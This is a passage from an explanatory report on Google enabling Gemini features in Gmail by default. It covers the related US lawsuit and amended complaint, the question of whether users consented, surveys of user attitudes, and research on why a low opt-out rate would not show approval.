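Wise agreed on 7 July. Federal courts can hear a case only from someone with a concrete injury, and the plaintiffs had described what Gemini could do with their mail but had not identified anything it had done. Wise gave examples of the missing evidence, such as targeted advertisements or personalised suggestions drawn from the plaintiffs' own data (Reuters, *Google defeats consumer lawsuit over Gemini data tracking claims*, 2026).

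The judge also found that the plaintiffs couldn't ask for a court order against future harm, because they could "eliminate any risk" of it by turning the feature off. Wen, a lawyer at a firm that defends technology companies in such cases, thinks the ruling could matter for the growing number of AI privacy claims.

The case failed before the court decided whether Google's default was lawful or whether users had consented to it. Wise gave the plaintiffs 21 days to amend their complaint.

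The missing evidence has become easier to get since the plaintiffs first sued, when free accounts didn't yet have automatic thread summaries. An American user can now screenshot Gemini's summary above a private conversation, which is good evidence that Gemini processed that conversation. The court might still ask what harm the summary did.

In an amended complaint, the users now accuse Google of turning Gemini on by default while presenting it as opt-in, according to MLex's *Gmail users files amended US claims against Google over Gemini integration* (18 August 2026). No court appears to have ruled on this version by early December 2026.

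### Have regulators acted?

No regulator or legislature appears to have taken public action over Gemini in Gmail specifically. That doesn't mean they approve of it, since regulators often investigate in private, and Google has avoided the most obvious complaint in Europe by having the features off by default there.

In September 2025, France's data protection authority, the CNIL, fined Google €325 million, partly for showing ads among Gmail users' emails without their consent. This decision is easy to confuse with the dispute over Gemini's default settings, but it did not concern Gemini.

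The other is about schools. On 1 December 2026, lawyers for parents and students sued Google in Texas, asking the court to make it disable AI features in its education products, according to Tech Justice Law's *Class Action Lawsuit Demands Google End Compulsory AI Features in Education Setting* (2026). Lawmakers including three House Democrats also asked the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission to investigate whether Google is preventing schools from limiting students' access to AI. Bot Mutiny's *Parents in Eight States Sue Google in Texas Federal Court* (2026) relays both stories from the Guardian. Gmail is one of Google's education products, so a win for the parents could change it in school accounts. It wouldn't decide whether Google needed to ask people with personal accounts before turning the features on.

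### Does an old choice cover a new feature?

The case for Google is that Gemini extends what Gmail already did when it sorted messages into tabs and suggested replies. Google also gave notice on its 2021 help page that new features that depended on users' data would come under the same settings. Someone who read that, kept the settings on and knows how to turn them off can't easily say that Google tricked them.

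Critics argue that people agreed to something much smaller. The January 2021 email listed tabs, suggested text, travel and parcel cards, and calendar entries. To make a travel card, software extracts a flight number and a time from a standard airline email. A thread summary restates a whole conversation, perhaps one about a divorce or a diagnosis, and answers to questions about the inbox can draw on years of mail. A person could reasonably want travel cards but refuse the other two features. The notice about future features didn't help people decide, because nobody could have known in 2021 what those features would be.

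Under the GDPR, people consent to a purpose rather than a technology, so critics have to show that Google is using the mail for something new, not just that Gemini is a new kind of system. Google could reply that the purpose, personalising Gmail, hasn't changed. But almost any feature would fit that description, so it's doubtful that a person who accepted it gave "specific" consent to any of them. The critics have the better argument here, though no court or regulator has ruled on it.

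The question affects Europeans too, even though the features are off by default there. Someone in Berlin might have turned everything on in January 2021 to keep the Promotions tab and see restaurant bookings in Maps. Google later split the Maps setting in two, and one half became the Workspace setting that thread summaries now require. If Google carried the old answer over to both halves, this person could have received summaries in German in June 2026 without Google ever asking about Gemini. Google may have asked again, perhaps with the pop-ups that Weinstein complained about. But if those were as confusing as Weinstein says, clicking "yes" would hardly be the informed and unambiguous consent that the GDPR requires.

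Most Americans never made an earlier choice that Google could extend to these features. The argument that they accepted the default because Google notified them works only if they saw the notice, and many people leave a default alone whatever they think of it. That argument is good enough for Help me write, which people have to request, but much weaker for thread summaries, which appear without a request.

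Giving Gmail users a better notice or asking them again wouldn't help the other people in the conversation. A friend who writes to a Gmail user from another service has no Google setting to change, and usually can't tell whether Gemini will summarise the message. The California law requires consent from everyone involved, which could make this a serious problem for Google if *Thele* gets far enough for the court to consider it.

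## How many users object?

Nobody appears to have published a reliable figure for how many Gmail users object to the Gemini features, or to having them on by default. Google's surveys show interest in AI that draws on people's own email, but the published results don't cover how people feel about having it on by default. Other surveys suggest that unease about AI is common, though they weren't about Gmail. Google hasn't said how many people have opted out, and a low number wouldn't show that everyone else approves.

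### Google's own surveys

In the survey Barnes cited before the January launch, 85% of users found AI in Gmail "most helpful" when it drew on their content. Munis quoted Barnes as saying that users "don't want a generic assistant".

That result compares tailored AI help with generic AI help. A person who wants neither could still agree that the tailored kind is better. BGR paraphrased the result as 85% of users thinking AI is useful when it can draw on personal content, which sounds much more like approval. Without the original question, readers can't tell which version is more accurate. Neither article says how many people Google surveyed or how it chose them, and Google left the 85% figure out of its launch announcement.

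Google (2025) gave more detail about a second survey, which the Harris Poll conducted for Google Workspace. The respondents were 1,007 people in the United States aged 22 to 39. All were knowledge workers in full-time work who held a leadership position or hoped to. Among them:

- 92% wanted AI with personalisation;
- 90% said they would be more inclined to use AI at work if its responses were personalised;
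- 89% would feel more comfortable sending a long email from their phone if AI could accurately capture their tone and the context.

Google's definition of personalisation includes using the contents of a person's email, so the results are somewhat relevant to Gmail. But Google's press release doesn't include the full questions, and two of the three results are about what people would do if the AI worked well. Someone could answer yes to both of those questions and still want the feature off until they turn it on.

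These respondents also aren't typical Gmail users. According to Axios' *As AI's novelty wears off, workers want it to be better* (2025), which dates the survey to September 2025, most appear to be power users, since 77% said they actively design parts of their workflow with AI. Munis and BGR cited the 92% as a finding about knowledge workers aged 22 to 39, without mentioning the leadership condition.

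Young Americans in general are more pessimistic about AI. McClain (2026) reported in *How opinions and use of AI differ by age*, for the Pew Research Center, that young adults are the age group most likely to think AI will be negative for society and for them personally. Both findings can be true, because ambitious office workers are only some of the young, and a person can want better AI at work while worrying about what it will do to their career.

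The published results from Google's two surveys don't show whether people wanted the Gmail features on by default. They also don't show how many people wanted summaries they hadn't requested, or how many would give up their inbox tabs to get rid of the summaries.

### Barnes's three types of user

In the March interview with Fortune, Barnes divided AI users into eager adopters, cautious learners who are still deciding what they want from AI, and pragmatic, everyday users (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Google’s guru of Gmail says there are 3 different types*). The pragmatic users want AI to solve a specific problem without complicated setup or a new routine to learn.

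The article doesn't give the share of people in any of the three groups, and it has no group for people who have already decided that they don't want AI in their email. Barnes may have left these people out because the article is about how people adopt AI. Anyone relying on this description would probably mistake a firm objector for a cautious learner who needs more time.

The pragmatic users, who don't want to configure anything, are unlikely to search two settings menus to turn the summaries off, even if they dislike them. Leaving the default on is therefore weak evidence that a user approves of it.

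Barnes also said that connecting personal data to the Gemini app is "totally opt-in", and Lichtenberg presented this as a way to let cautious and pragmatic users wait until they are ready. That is a good argument for asking first, and it applies equally to thread summaries, which Google turned on for most Americans without asking.

### Surveys by others

The closest thing to an independent survey about AI in email comes from Validity, which sells email tools to marketers. Half of the consumers it polled felt comfortable with an AI tool reading all their emails, and the other half were uncomfortable to varying degrees, according to MediaPost's *AI Teasers*. Validity's own *What consumers really think of AI in the inbox* reports that 50% of consumers in 2026 were sceptical of AI-produced email content, including summaries.

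Validity has a commercial interest in the subject, but no obvious reason to exaggerate people's doubts. If Gmail's users resemble the people it polled, discomfort is common among them. The poll doesn't show that half of them object to Gemini, since "uncomfortable" can mean anything from slight unease to firm refusal. Many people also use summaries despite any doubts. MediaPost reported that 35% read the summary and then open the full email, while 15% read it and decide not to open the message.

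A larger survey asked 2,055 UK adults about AI in general. Deltapoll conducted it in June 2026 for King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* (2026). It found that 42% deliberately limit their AI use, including some who are positive about AI. The most common reason was privacy and security concerns, at 29%, followed by a preference for working the way they already do, at 22%. And 70% thought it would be difficult or impossible to avoid AI even if they wanted to.

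The 42% doesn't measure how many people object to Gemini in Gmail, because someone might limit AI by not asking chatbots medical questions, yet be happy with a summary of a long email thread. Smart features are also off by default in the UK, so most British users haven't had the experience Americans complained about. The survey does show that using AI isn't the same as approving of it. Generation Z, the youngest adults, were more likely than millennials and baby boomers both to use AI regularly and to limit their use of it.

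Other polls measure how many people choose to use AI for writing. YouGov's *Who uses AI to write?* found that 51% of Americans never do, down from 60% the previous August, and 17% do so at least weekly, up from 12%. Verian's *Nearly seven in ten Britons use AI for at least one purpose* found that 29% of people in Britain use it to write letters, emails or other short messages.

These figures suggest a growing demand for tools like Help me write. They are much weaker evidence of demand for thread summaries, which are on by default, because a person who asks a chatbot to draft a complaint to their landlord has chosen to use AI for that message. The 51% aren't necessarily objectors either, since many of them may not need help with writing.

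### Usage figures and departures

Google publishes usage figures for several AI products, but apparently not for Gemini in Gmail. On the *Q2 2026 earnings call* in July, Google CEO Pichai (2026) reported 950 million monthly users for the Gemini app and more than 1 billion for AI Mode in Search. He also said that in June over 140 million people used Ask YouTube, which answers questions about videos. He gave no number for Gmail's summaries or drafting tools.

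*Google Gemini Passes 1B Monthly Users, 63% Now Use Voice* (Southern, 2026) reports that the Gemini app passed 1 billion monthly users in August. This figure isn't evidence about Gmail, because people have to open the Gemini app or website themselves, whereas Gmail's AI features are switched on by default.

A count of people who had seen a thread summary wouldn't help much either, because it would include people who were glad to have the summary, people who scrolled past it and people who were annoyed by it. A count of people who typed an instruction into Help me write would be better evidence of demand, because those people had to ask for the AI's help.

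There is no known published opt-out rate for Gemini in Gmail, or measured count of people leaving Gmail because of it. A rise in Proton's customers wouldn't show how many left over Gemini, because people switch for several reasons at once and many keep their old Gmail address.

### Why comments can't be turned into a percentage

People annoyed by Gemini are more likely to read an article about disabling it, and more likely to leave a comment. In the thread about Proton's guide, the lopsided vote for the comment against forced AI shows only that the readers who voted tended to agree with it.

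Suppose that 10,000 Americans complain in public and that the features reached 100 million people. That would happen if 1% of those people objected and one objector in 100 posted a comment, but also if half objected and one objector in 5,000 did.

Readers' polls have the same weakness, no matter how many people vote. A poll placed below instructions for turning Gemini off mostly reaches people who were looking for those instructions.

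Utz, Degeling and colleagues (2019), in *(Un)informed Consent*, ran into a similar difficulty while studying cookie notices on a German shopping website. They invited visitors to take a short survey for a chance to win €25 vouchers. Only 110 people completed it, or 0.37% of the 29,712 who had interacted with a notice or stayed longer than 30 seconds. Of the 61 respondents who had clicked on a notice, 44 said they clicked because it annoyed them. But annoyed visitors may have been keener to answer questions about cookie notices. The researchers had too few answers to analyse the survey statistically, and relied on recorded clicks for their main results.

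### Why a low opt-out rate wouldn't show approval

People tend to keep the default option. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 datasets, covering 73,675 people, that each compared an opt-in version of a choice with an opt-out version. On average, the opt-out version raised uptake by 0.68 standard deviations, a fairly large effect for this kind of research. Where the choice was yes or no, uptake was about 27 percentage points higher. So if 40% of people would tick a box to join something, roughly 67% might stay in if the box were already ticked.

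The results vary widely around the average. Of the 58 results, 46 showed a clear effect in the expected direction, ten showed no clear effect and two went the other way. Subtracting 27 points from Gmail's user numbers therefore wouldn't give the number of willing users.

Some of the patterns Jachimowicz and colleagues found suggest that the default has a strong effect in Gmail. Defaults worked better for consumer choices, when people took the default as a recommendation, and when it felt like the status quo. Users who trust Google may be more likely to assume it turned summaries on for a good reason, but even those who distrust it have to find the settings to turn them off. The researchers found no clear effect from the effort of opting out, although few of the studies varied that effort much.

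*The Limits of Defaults* (White et al., 2021) found that defaults had more influence when people decided quickly, and little or none when they had longer. Most Gmail users have probably spent no time deciding whether to keep the AI features on, because Google didn't ask them.

#### The cookie experiment

Utz and colleagues tested how much a default affects a privacy choice on a real website. In one of their three experiments, they varied the cookie notice shown to about 36,000 visitors. Some saw a list of purposes or companies with every box already ticked, and others saw the same list with the optional boxes empty.

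Around 30% of visitors on phones and 10% on computers accepted everything when the boxes were already ticked. When the boxes were empty, fewer than 0.1% did, and between 1% and 4% allowed at least one item. The website assigned the notices in rotation, so the difference almost certainly came from the notices rather than the visitors.

The researchers compared their results with records from Cookiebot, a company that supplies such notices to other websites. Among people who made an all-or-nothing choice on a Cookiebot notice, 98.84% accepted everything when the boxes were already ticked, compared with 5.59% when the boxes were unticked. This comparison is weaker because the two groups were using different websites, but it covers about 3 million decisions.

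Most of the German visitors apparently didn't care enough to tick or untick boxes, so the website owner's choice of default largely determined the result. When the notice had plain "Accept" and "Decline" buttons, more people accepted than declined, so the 99.9% figure doesn't show how many visitors objected to cookies.

Gmail differs from a shopping website in ways that could make the effect larger or smaller. Smart features are useful to the user, so people have a better reason to leave them on than to accept advertising cookies. But the cookie boxes were on the screen, while Gmail's controls are in settings that many users never open.

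Some people also don't believe that refusing works. When Utz and colleagues asked what would happen after clicking "Decline", 12 of 94 respondents expected the website to act as if they had accepted, and 28 expected to lose access to it. The sample is too small and self-selected to show how common these beliefs are, but a Gmail user who shares them has little reason to opt out, even if they object strongly.

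### A hypothetical opt-out rate

In an invented example, 300 of 1,000 Gmail users (30%) object to the Gemini features. Half of the objectors know there is a setting to turn them off. A third of those 150 are willing to lose the other features the setting also turns off, so 50 people opt out. The opt-out rate is 5%, one-sixth of the share who object.

The same 5% could come from very different groups of users:

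| Users who object, out of 1,000 | Objectors who know of the setting | Those who also accept the lost features and opt out | Opt-out rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 150 | 50 | 5% |
| 300 | 150 | 50 | 5% |
| 100 | 75 | 50 | 5% |
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 5% |

In the last row, everyone who objects knows how to turn the setting off and does so, so Google could fairly say that 95% of users have no objection. In the first row, the opt-out rate is the same even though most users object. To tell the two cases apart, Google would need to know how many people have heard of the setting and how many leave it on only to keep their tabs or parcel tracking.

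A 5% opt-out rate doesn't necessarily mean that at least 5% of users object to Gemini. Some people turned smart features off years ago because they disliked Smart Compose or didn't want their mail sorted into tabs. If 20 of every 50 people who opted out did so for those reasons and have no opinion about Gemini, the rate shows only that at least 3% of users object.
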